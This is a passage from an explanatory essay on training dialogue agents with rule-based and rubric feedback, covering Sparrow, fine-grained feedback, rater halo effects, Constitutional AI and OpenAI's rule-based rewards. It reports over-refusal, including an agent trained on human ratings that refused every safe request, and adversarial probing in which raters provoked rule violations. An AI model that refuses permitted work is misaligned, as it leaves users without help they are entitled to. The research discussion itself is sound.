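Raters who tried to make the finished agent break a rule succeeded in 8% of dialogues. Sources differ on the rate for the prompted Chinchilla model it started from. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of Sparrow, says the original model broke the rules "roughly 3x more often", or about 24% of the time. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the rate at 20%. The figures are compatible if DeepMind rounded a ratio of 2.5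 up to 3. On either figure, training and reranking together cut the rate of violations by well over half.

Raters still chose Sparrow's replies more often than those of two versions of the prompted model, one that always searched the web and one that never did. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking gave the best results.

People judged the probing dialogues, so the lower violation rate isn't just the result of the agent exploiting errors in the rule model. But the raters used the same rules the agent had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would follow new ones.

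The team also ran ablations, training versions of the agent with parts of the method left out. Training on the preference score alone made the agent more popular but also more likely to break the rules, and adding the rule scores and the probing conversations reduced violations. This is good evidence that an agent needs a separate signal about harmful behaviour, but not that the signal has to come from 23 rules. To test that, the team would have had to train another agent on the same conversations with a single general safety score and have the same raters probe it.

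### Evidence for factual claims

Sparrow also got better at supporting its claims with evidence, but for a different reason. When Sparrow searches the web, it receives a short extract from the results before it replies. Raters in the preference task assessed this evidence before choosing the best candidate, so the preference model learned to favour useful evidence. Only half of Sparrow's eight candidates come with evidence, so reranking also determines whether the user sees any.

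Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies that cited evidence to be both plausible and supported by it. According to *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, the figure for the prompted model was 61%. The improvement came from the search system and the preference judgements, and an agent trained without the misinformation rules might have done just as well. A supported reply may still be false, because the extract may come from an unreliable page. DeepMind says that checking Sparrow's answers for correctness is difficult even for experts, so it asked raters about plausibility and support instead.

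### Where training made little difference

The overall violation rate hides large differences between rules. Sparrow became harder to provoke into breaking most of them, but Glaese and colleagues found no significant change for the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Sparrow also showed more bias on some tests after training, a kind of harm that raters can't see in a single reply.

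A result that isn't significant may only mean there were too few dialogues to detect a change. Suppose training cut the violation rate for insults from 10% to 5%. With 50 probing dialogues for each version of the agent, the difference would be about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the team would need around 430 dialogues for each version.

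Glaese and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that they had collected less data on stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, because they limited how much harmful language raters dealt with. This probably mattered, although a shared rule model should be able to partly compensate by learning from other rules.

Another possible explanation is that web searches worked against the rules by giving Sparrow convincing support for answers on medical and financial topics, sometimes from internet forums. If a user asks how to treat a sore knee and the search finds a post that recommends a particular exercise, a reply that repeats the recommendation is plausible and well supported. That reply does well on the questions raters answered in the preference task, but the medical rule forbids it even if the post is right.

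The team also blames the preference raters' unfamiliarity with the rules. People who ask for advice usually want it, so a rater who doesn't know the rule against giving it will tend to prefer a reply that does. The ablation is consistent with this explanation. A developer could test it by showing preference raters the rules, or by discarding any comparison in which the preferred reply breaks one.

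Dilution may have contributed too, although the team doesn't list it among its explanations. Medical advice can break one rule while following the other 22, so under the reranking formula it needs only a small advantage in appeal to be chosen. A developer could easily check this by taking the eight candidates from each probing dialogue, choosing again with the minimum or with a higher weight on the medical rule, and asking raters to judge the new choices.

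## Do separate human judgements help outside Sparrow?

The Sparrow team didn't train a second agent on a single general safety score to compare with the one trained on its 23 rules. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison, on a different task, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They had the same raters judge answers both by separate faults and by overall preference, then trained a model on each kind of judgement.

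### Marking the faults in an answer

The task was to answer ambiguous questions in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. One question asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a year in which two people held the office. The team had 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They first trained T5-large, a small language model for its time, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. Raters then judged the model's answers to the remaining training questions and the development questions.

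Raters highlighted the faulty words in each answer and chose the type of fault. They also marked any passage sentences containing information the answer had left out. The team trained one reward model for each of three kinds of fault.

| Fault | Unit scored | Raters agreed | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
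| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

Raters spent about six minutes per question on each task, but the tasks covered different numbers of answers. In that time, a rater either marked and corrected one answer or made overall judgements of four answers by comparing them in pairs, which took six comparisons.

Wu and colleagues say that raters agreed more about the separate faults than about the overall comparisons, but they give no figure for the comparisons. The percentages in the table also include agreement by chance. Raters found missing information in 75% of answers, so two people guessing at that rate would disagree 37.5% of the time. The raters disagreed 15% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.6. That is a little higher than the 0.53 for Sparrow's merged rules, but these raters had the relevant passages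 and a human-written answer to refer to.

The reward model trained on overall preferences predicted raters' choices only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues take the gap between this and the 70.9% for missing information as support for their view that overall judgements are more ambiguous. However, the team determined the winners in the missing-information pairs by measuring how well each answer covered the same passage sentences as a rater's corrected version, rather than by asking people to choose directly. Labels produced by a formula are likely to be more regular than people's choices, which would make them easier to predict.

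### Better answers, for two possible reasons

The model trained on separate faults did better than the one trained on preferences. According to the reward models, 81.6% of its sentences were free of factual errors, compared with 78.1%, and 51.3% of its sentence parts were relevant and coherent, compared with 48.2%. These scores are biased towards the first model because it was trained with the same reward models. Human judgements on 200 test questions, which avoid this bias, rated the first model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

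They also preferred its answers overall, by 30.5% to 24.5% (61 wins to 49), and the rest were ties. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly 30% of the time. Separate judgements clearly made answers more complete, but the evidence that people liked the answers better is weak. The baseline was also weak, because its reward model did little better than guessing.

The method judges each kind of fault separately and also scores each segment of the text, so that the model learns where it went wrong. The preference model gave one score to the whole answer. Separating the effects of these two differences would have required a version with three scores for each whole answer, or one with a single overall score for each sentence.

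Their other experiment tests only the scoring of segments. They trained GPT-2 to continue sentences without becoming toxic, and used an existing classifier, Perspective, as the reward model. In one version, the reward was $1 - P(y)$ for the finished text $y$, where $P$ is the toxicity score. In the other, each sentence earned a reward equal to the change it made:

$$r_j = P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)$$

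Suppose the toxicity score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the three sentences receive rewards of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. Their total is −0.5, while the finished text receives +0.5 under the other scheme. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both schemes rank finished texts in the same order. The sentence rewards also show that the second sentence added most of the toxicity.

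The average toxicity of the worst of four continuations fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Training with a reward per sentence also took fewer steps to reduce toxicity. Toxicity was the only fault judged in this experiment, so the improvement isn't evidence that splitting a judgement into several rules helps. Sparrow's rule model scored whole dialogues, so it couldn't have provided the benefit of rewarding each sentence.

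### When the reward models compete

Wu and colleagues found that improving one score often made another worse. They trained three versions of the question-answering model that differed only in the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Relevant and coherent parts | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
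| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Relevance and completeness compete because a model can avoid leaving anything out by including everything. Accuracy also falls when a model is pushed towards relevance, because it answers the question directly and copies less from the passages. More than 80% of the factual errors that raters marked were in direct answers.

Removing a reward model altogether shows which faults it had prevented. Without the relevance model, the average length rose from 102 to 179, and one answer about the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia* gave the same $2 billion figure twice. Without the factuality model, the answer to the same question was short and wrongly gave the $2 billion cost of the entire disaster as the cost of raising the ship.

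Raters who give a single overall preference each make these trade-offs themselves, whereas separate scores let a developer make them by choosing how much weight each score gets. This advantage depends on the scores measuring different things.

### One impression, several scores

People often let a general impression affect their judgement of particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil's handwriting may give the essay higher marks for its argument. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for this effect in human ratings to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920, and cites the effect as a reason to judge criteria one at a time.

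Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of a halo effect in human judgements of language models. Their raters checked replies for ten kinds of error, including harmful content, repetition and factual mistakes. Some replies were decoys the model wrote for a different request. A decoy should fail on relevance, but it is no more likely than other replies to contain false statements. The raters had explicit instructions to pass correct but irrelevant replies on factuality. They still marked decoys down for factual errors and self-contradiction, probably because they had already decided that the replies were bad.

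In a second experiment, the team told models to answer either cautiously or very confidently. Raters, who couldn't see these instructions, checked the replies for factual errors, and the three researchers checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Tone requested | Replies with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
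| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 50 to 60 replies per tone, so their percentages are rough. But their sample suggests that confident replies contained at least as many errors as ordinary ones, though raters found only half as many.

The raters had little time to check facts. They earned £0.60 for examining two replies, and the median pay of over £13 an hour implies that this took less than three minutes. With so little time, it is tempting to trust a confident tone instead of looking something up. Overall scores were also a weak check on accuracy. When a different group rated general quality, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A separate question about facts therefore makes sure that raters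 consider them, but doesn't make their answers accurate.

A halo can also survive the averaging of many scores. Suppose a reply's score on criterion $k$ is its true merit $t_k$ plus a share $h$ of the rater's general impression $g$. The average over $n$ criteria is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(t_k + hg) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k + hg$$

Averaging the scores for $n$ rules divides the effect of a single violation by $n$, but doesn't reduce a halo effect that raises every score. With 23 rules, a confident tone that added 0.05 to every score would outweigh a violation that took 1 point off one of them. Adding more raters wouldn't help if the tone impressed them all.

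Sparrow limited each rater to five rules per dialogue, which offered some protection against one answer influencing the next. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), which proposes a method for evaluating chatbots, goes further by dividing 16 yes-or-no questions among eight independent tasks. This stops that influence, but each rater still reads the whole conversation and forms an impression of it.

### Are correlated scores a sign of halo?

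For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA had people rate about 37,000 replies from 0 to 4, separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other four ratings together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used several raters for each reply, so it also shows which qualities people could agree on. The agreement figures below are a form of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance, as alpha does, and penalises large differences more than small ones.

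| Quality | Agreement at first | After better guidance and checks | After filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Raters agreed more about overall helpfulness than about three of the four narrower qualities. Filtering widened this gap by discarding replies whose helpfulness ratings differed widely, but the gap existed before that. Nearly all the replies were coherent, which also lowers agreement on coherence once chance is taken into account. Even so, a narrow question can be unclear. For example, "How complex is this reply?" gives a rater less to look for than "Does this reply offer financial advice?"

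Correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness ratings added little information. The NVIDIA team's explanation is that once all replies are coherent, a reply's helpfulness depends on its accuracy. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, because the same people gave both ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores matched the error checks more closely when the same raters did both, which suggests that some of the match comes from using the same raters.

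The same ambiguity affects *SpeechCritic* (2026), in which human votes on five qualities of synthetic speech predicted the overall favourite about 92% of the time. The five qualities may be what listeners care about, or the overall favourite may have influenced all five votes. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared machine-written surveys of research literature. Their choice of the better content matched their choice of the better outline in 69.4% of cases, but their choice of the better references in only 55.6%. The researchers suspect that neat headings influenced judgements of content, but good organisation and good content may simply go together.

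Researchers who study essay marking try to separate the two explanations. They estimate each essay's expected score from its quality and the marker's strictness, subtract it from the actual score, and check whether the remaining errors on different traits are still correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that trained human markers' raw scores on different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, which fell to between about zero and 0.26 after the subtraction. Most of the raw correlation therefore came from real differences between essays. But when the researchers estimated the expected scores from human and machine marks together, the remaining correlations for the same markers were higher, at 0.36 to 0.59, so the measured size of a halo depends heavily on the method used.

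NVIDIA's later work moved away from separate ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five qualities and another on helpfulness alone. The models scored 92.4 and 93.0 respectively on RewardBench, a difference small enough to be chance. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model shows why a reply is better. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) then collected more than 40,000 overall preferences, each with a reason of one or two sentences. Written reasons keep some of the detail that separate ratings provide, and let raters mention faults not listed in advance.

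### Separate questions or clearer ones?

Some direct comparisons favour separate judgements. In the Safe RLHF project, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time about safety, compared with 61.7% when they made a single combined judgement. A combined judgement requires raters to weigh helpfulness against risk, and they may do this differently even if they see the same strengths and faults. A follow-up, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), reports that models trained on the separate judgements were significantly better. But their training also used the adjustable limit on harm described earlier, which may account for some of the improvement.

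Better instructions can raise agreement without splitting a judgement into separate rules. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that handle images and text, told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. Unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%. Separate rules usually come with more precise wording, so some of their apparent advantage may come from the wording.

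Separate scoring can also work less well than comparison. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested people on pieces of work prepared with a known order of quality. They recovered that order substantially better by comparing pieces than by scoring each against a list of criteria, and took less than half the time. One proposed explanation is that people find it easier to tell two things apart than to give either an absolute score. If so, the disadvantage comes from scoring replies in isolation, and raters could instead compare two replies on one criterion at a time.

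In a small study in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters chose the better of two replies overall, then answered two or three questions comparing them on particular qualities. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100% for the overall choice and from 58% to 100% for the qualities. The researchers had picked most of the 23 pairs because language models disagreed about them, and they warn that the overall choice may have influenced the later answers.

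The case for separate human judgements is therefore strongest where raters can point to a fault in the text and check it against evidence, as they did in Wu and colleagues' study. The separate judgements in that study also let developers control trade-offs that an overall preference hides. But none of these studies varied the number of questions while keeping the wording, answer format, raters' time and training method the same.

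## Can language models do the rule-by-rule judging?

Glaese and colleagues needed 27,522 ratings to train Sparrow's rule model, and some of their raters found the work upsetting. Later developers gave much of this judging to a grader, a language model that judges whether a reply meets a written criterion. Sparrow's rule model did much the same, but it first had to learn from people's ratings. A grader usually works from written instructions and a few examples, so people label replies mainly to check its judgments.

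### Written principles instead of human labels

Three months after the Sparrow paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described an assistant that Anthropic had trained to be harmless without human labels for harm. The team wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a provocative request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrites the answer. The team repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per request, then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

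The second stage is RLHF with a feedback model judging the replies to provocative requests. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each request, and the feedback model receives the conversation, both replies and one random principle. One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. If it gives A 70%, the preference model is trained on a target of 0.7 instead of 1, which worked much better. The team produced 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a single preference model on both.

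Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. But the comparison favoured it, because Anthropic had collected the human labels under older instructions that probably rewarded evasive replies, whereas these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer replies that explained their objections. The experiment shows that a model can supply usable labels for harm, but not that they are better than labels from people with the same instructions.

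This is only partly rule-by-rule judging. Each comparison used one principle, but the preference model never received that principle's text, so all 16 principles merged into one score. Many of the principles were also general. Mu and colleagues object that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the rater, whether a model or a person, to decide what counts as harm.

### Yes-or-no propositions

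OpenAI's rule-based rewards are much closer to Sparrow. Mu and colleagues started from a written policy that sorts requests into types and specifies how to respond to each. For example, a request for malware should get a short apology and a refusal. A user who mentions suicide should get an empathetic reply that declines to give methods. A question about how to "kill" a computer process should get an answer.

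The team then broke these descriptions into 21 propositions, each true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". Several match Sparrow's rules, including those on threats, insults and claims to have human feelings. Some of the others describe things a reply should do. Whether a proposition counts for or against a reply depends on the request. For example, "expresses inability to comply" counts for a reply to a request for malware but against a reply to a question about a computer process.

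A reply's rank depends on which combination of propositions is true of it. In a simplified version, an ideal refusal apologises, declines and does not judge the user. A less good refusal declines but is judgmental, and a reply that supplies the requested malware is unacceptable. The full system sorts replies into five such classes.

For each proposition, the grader receives the conversation, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and has to answer "yes" or "no". Its probability of "yes" is a feature, written $\phi_i$. The total reward is

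$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{preference}}$ comes from an ordinary preference model trained only on helpfulness, and $w_i$ is the weight of proposition $i$.

Suppose a user asks for malware. With invented weights of 0.5 for an apology, 1 for declining, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content, three possible replies might score as follows.

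| Reply | Preference score | Apology | Declines | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.35 | 1.75 |
| Lecture and refusal | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.38 | 0.22 |
| Working malware | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −2.90 | −1.90 |

The preference model alone would have scored the malware higher, because it learned to judge only helpfulness. Adding the rule score reverses the order. Unlike Sparrow's formulas, this formula doesn't average over the rules, so adding more propositions doesn't dilute a serious violation.

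A plain sum can't capture every combination of features. For example, an apology improves a refusal but doesn't make it acceptable to provide malware. The team therefore also gave the model features for the five classes, calculated by multiplying the relevant probabilities. In this example, the polite refusal would get $0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.88$ for "ideal" and the lecture about 0.01, before a final rescaling across classes.

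### Fitting the weights

Sparrow's developers gave every rule the same weight. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to examples. For each of about 6,700 requests, they had a model write four replies on purpose: an ideal one, two with random faults such as a lecture, and one with the forbidden content (or the equivalent for other types of request). The policy fixes the order of these replies, so nobody had to rank them. The weights then minimise the hinge loss, which for a better reply $a$ and a worse reply $b$ is

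$$L = \max(0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a)$$

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. In the table, the polite refusal leads the lecture by 1.53, so this pair needs no correction. If the weight on judgmental language were only −0.5, the totals would be 1.80 and 1.12, the lead would be 0.68 and the loss 0.32. Fitting would then make that weight more negative. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per type were enough.

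People labelled only 518 replies, which OpenAI used to test and reword the grader's instructions, while Sparrow's raters had produced 14,576 probing dialogues. The newer method's advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks from these counts, because OpenAI still needed human comparisons for the helpfulness model and needed a moderation model to find risky requests. Even so, people labelled far less harmful text.

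### How accurate was the grader?

The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. The table also shows ranking errors, in which a worse reply scored above the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
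| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smallest model did worse than chance, possibly because it gave nearly the same answer every time. On disallowed content, it was right 7.4% of the time, and the next model up was right 92.5% of the time. These scores add up to almost 100%, as they would if one model nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always answered "no". If so, the largest model's 96.9% on this proposition is only about four points better than the score of a program that never reports disallowed content.

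The largest grader did best on threats (99.6%) and insults (99.2%), and worst on whether a reply was complete and accurate (82.9%). The team tuned the grader's instructions on the same labelled replies they used to measure its accuracy, so it may be less accurate on new replies. But more recent models are probably more accurate than this one, which was about the size of GPT-4.

With an average accuracy of 93.6%, a grader that judged 15 propositions about a refusal would get all 15 right only about 37% of the time, if its errors were independent. Yet the ideal reply almost always ranked first. Partial probabilities and overlapping propositions can limit the effect of a single error, which makes a weighted set of judgements more reliable than any one of them. The ranking test was also fairly easy, because the team had written the worse replies to be clearly faulty, used its own graders to confirm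 the faults, and discarded replies that didn't pass.

### Did the trained agent improve?

Researchers on the OpenAI team compared three agents without knowing which was which. They judged 353 requests, of which 70 called for a refusal.

| Agent | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
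| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the other two columns, so doing badly on either lowers it sharply. The lead of the agent trained with rule-based rewards is about 3.6 times its standard error over the human-feedback agent, but only about 1.2 times over the helpful-only agent, which could easily be chance. The difference between the rule-based and helpful-only agents is clearer in other tests. One used 790 unsafe requests from real users and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in training. Llama Guard classified as safe 85.7% of the helpful-only agent's replies, 95.2% of the rule-based agent's and 98.8% of the human-feedback agent's.

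Human feedback therefore produced the agent that was both the safest and the most likely to refuse a harmless request. The combined score gives equal weight to unsafe content and needless refusals, so a developer who cared much more about unsafe content might reasonably choose the agent with the lower score.

The human ratings also caused the first agent trained on them to refuse every safe request in the test. Annotators had rated many refusals highly where refusal was right, but only a third of the safe requests came with a badly rated refusal. The team replaced some replies with refusals and trained again, and the table shows the retrained agent. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader scores whatever the agent writes during training, including refusals that aren't in the data.

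The annotators gave each reply an overall rating from 1 to 7, while the grader judged separate propositions, so the experiment doesn't compare people with models on the same task. To separate the effect of who judged from the effect of what they judged, the team would have needed people to judge the propositions too, or a grader to give overall ratings.

Mu and colleagues varied several other parts, using a medium-sized agent. When they cut the human data to 518 replies, the combined score was 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the rules, although different annotators had labelled the two sets. Weights set by hand made the agent refuse more safe requests. Larger graders reduced needless refusals but left safety about the same. The team adds that rules would be harder to write for a task such as producing a good essay, and suggests using rules for clear requirements ("Don't use slang") and human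 preferences for the rest.

### A separate list for every prompt

Safety policies apply to many conversations, but most of what makes an answer good depends on the question. By 2025, researchers were writing a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, for each prompt. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test with 5,000 clinical conversations. Clinicians wrote its criteria, about 48,000 in total, and a grader applies them to a model's answers.

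Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train an agent. For some 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a language model read a reference answer and wrote about seven or eight criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. If $c_j$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

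with weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones (the reason for a partial dose, the calculation and the patient's data), one optional item and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3.

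Suppose a reply calculates 780 correctly and recommends all of it. It fails the items on the dose, the reason and the pitfall. If the grader passes it on the other four items, it scores $2.7/5.3 \approx 0.51$. This dangerous reply beats one that recommends 150 and explains the risk but shows no working, which scores $2.6/5.3 \approx 0.49$. A strict grader might fail the dangerous reply on two of the four items, because they also mention caution. Still, a list written for one question can let presentation outweigh safety, much as Sparrow's average could.

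Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than judging each item and adding up the results. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations for agents trained with these single scores.

| What the grader received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and reply only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
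| A list written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| A list written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The lists clearly helped, but the grader used them as reminders of what to look for when giving an overall verdict and didn't judge each item separately. A fixed list of general criteria for every question, such as concise and correct, did worse than lists written for each question. Those criteria were much vaguer than Sparrow's rules, so this result is stronger evidence against generic standards than against fixed ones. The weights mattered little. Dropping the labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full design in the same set of runs.

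### Separate questions with the same grader

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing separate judgements. The team built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. Small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways those answers could fail. In a manual check of 50 instructions, this method produced better-separated questions than asking for a checklist directly.

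The grader scored each reply from 0 to 100 on every item, and the team averaged 25 of these scores to reduce noise. When a program could check an item exactly, such as a minimum number of commas, the program's result counted for half the score. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to prefer the better reply in each pair. They trained other versions on preferences from reward models or from the same grader without a checklist.

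| Source of the preferences | Formatting instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended instructions (InFoBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting agent) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Grader, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Grader, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Grader with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The methods in the second and last rows used the same grader, with nearly the same instructions and number of samples. Training on one overall score made the agent worse, while training on the checklists made it better on both tests. This comparison isolates the effect of separate questions better than any of the studies of human raters. However, the checklist method also added information about likely failures and used the exact checks by program. Both tests also reward meeting a series of explicit requirements, which is what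 the checklists trained the agent to do. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, the Skywork reward model beat the checklists by a wide margin.

Checklists can also supplement rewards based on checking for a right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in mathematics that uses criteria to penalise faulty reasoning that still reaches the right answer, and work in which combining exact checks with rubrics beat using either alone.

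### When the list is wrong

A poor criterion can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models write their own checklists and then choose the better of two replies. In each pair, the worse reply was more polished. GPT-5 rated the checklists, and the researchers compared good and bad ones on the same 300 pairs.

| Checklist | Tulu 3 chose correctly | Qwen3 chose correctly |
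|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated low | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Rated high | 58.5% | 74.7% |

GPT-5 rated the checklists partly on how well they distinguished the right reply from the wrong one, so some of the gap follows from how the researchers sorted them. Still, the drop below the first row's score shows that a bad checklist can lead a grader to the wrong answer when it would have chosen correctly by itself. The average checklist made almost no difference.

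To address this, the researchers trained the grader to judge the checklist first and ignore it if it seemed misleading. Average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks was 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3, up from 55.0% and 74.7% for graders that used no checklist. Agents trained with the new graders also had higher length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, which rose from 19.0% to 25.0% and from 38.2% to 40.9%.

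In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the criteria depend on the replies as well as the question. The grader first lists the differences between two replies, then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a general guide called a meta-rubric. It compares the replies on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. The grader does this with the replies in both orders and accepts a preference only if the two results agree. If both replies are equally polite, a criterion about politeness won't affect the comparison. For the same reason, though, two replies that both offer forbidden medical advice may get no criterion about advice, so a method like this needs a fixed check for rules that must always hold. The team does use fixed checks for exact requirements such as length and format.

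### Better graders don't always train better agents

On four reward-model benchmarks, Jia and colleagues' system averaged 89.4%, compared with 84.3% for the strongest open reward model. Its grader had 235 billion parameters, and the reward model had 8 billion. When the system and a reward model used the same 8-billion-parameter base, the system scored 82.6% and the reward model 77.6%, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. These scores measure the grader before anyone uses it to train an agent.

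The trained agent gained less. Its average on five tests was 71.3, compared with 68.4 for an agent trained on a conventional reward model. Most of the difference came from one test, JudgeMark, where the score rose by 10.6 points. The average gain on the other four was about one point, and the score on a test of emotional intelligence fell slightly.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer split between the two measures. To see whether a very small model could replace a large grader, they tested three approaches. The first had the model write its verdict. The second compared its probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as Sparrow's rule model and OpenAI's graders do. The third used GPT-4o's labels to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal numbers. The F1 scores below are for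 science questions and are averaged over met and unmet criteria.

| Grader | Written verdict | "Yes" or "No" probability | Probe | Agent trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

A small model can evidently contain information about a reply that doesn't appear in its answers when it is prompted. Sparrow's developers compared their rule model with a general classifier that used a similar linear layer. Xie and colleagues' result suggests that this layer may not have disadvantaged the classifier much, although they left the underlying model unchanged and Sparrow's developers trained theirs.

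In the last column, the untrained agent scores 0.232. The most accurate probe trained the worst of the four agents, so a developer who chose a grader by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one. The training method, GRPO, samples several replies to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If a grader gives every reply about 0.95, the agent learns almost nothing from the comparison, however accurate those judgements are. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave more rewards near the limits of the scale, which they offer as a possible explanation. The agents came from a single experimental set-up, so another run could change their order.

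### The work that remains for people

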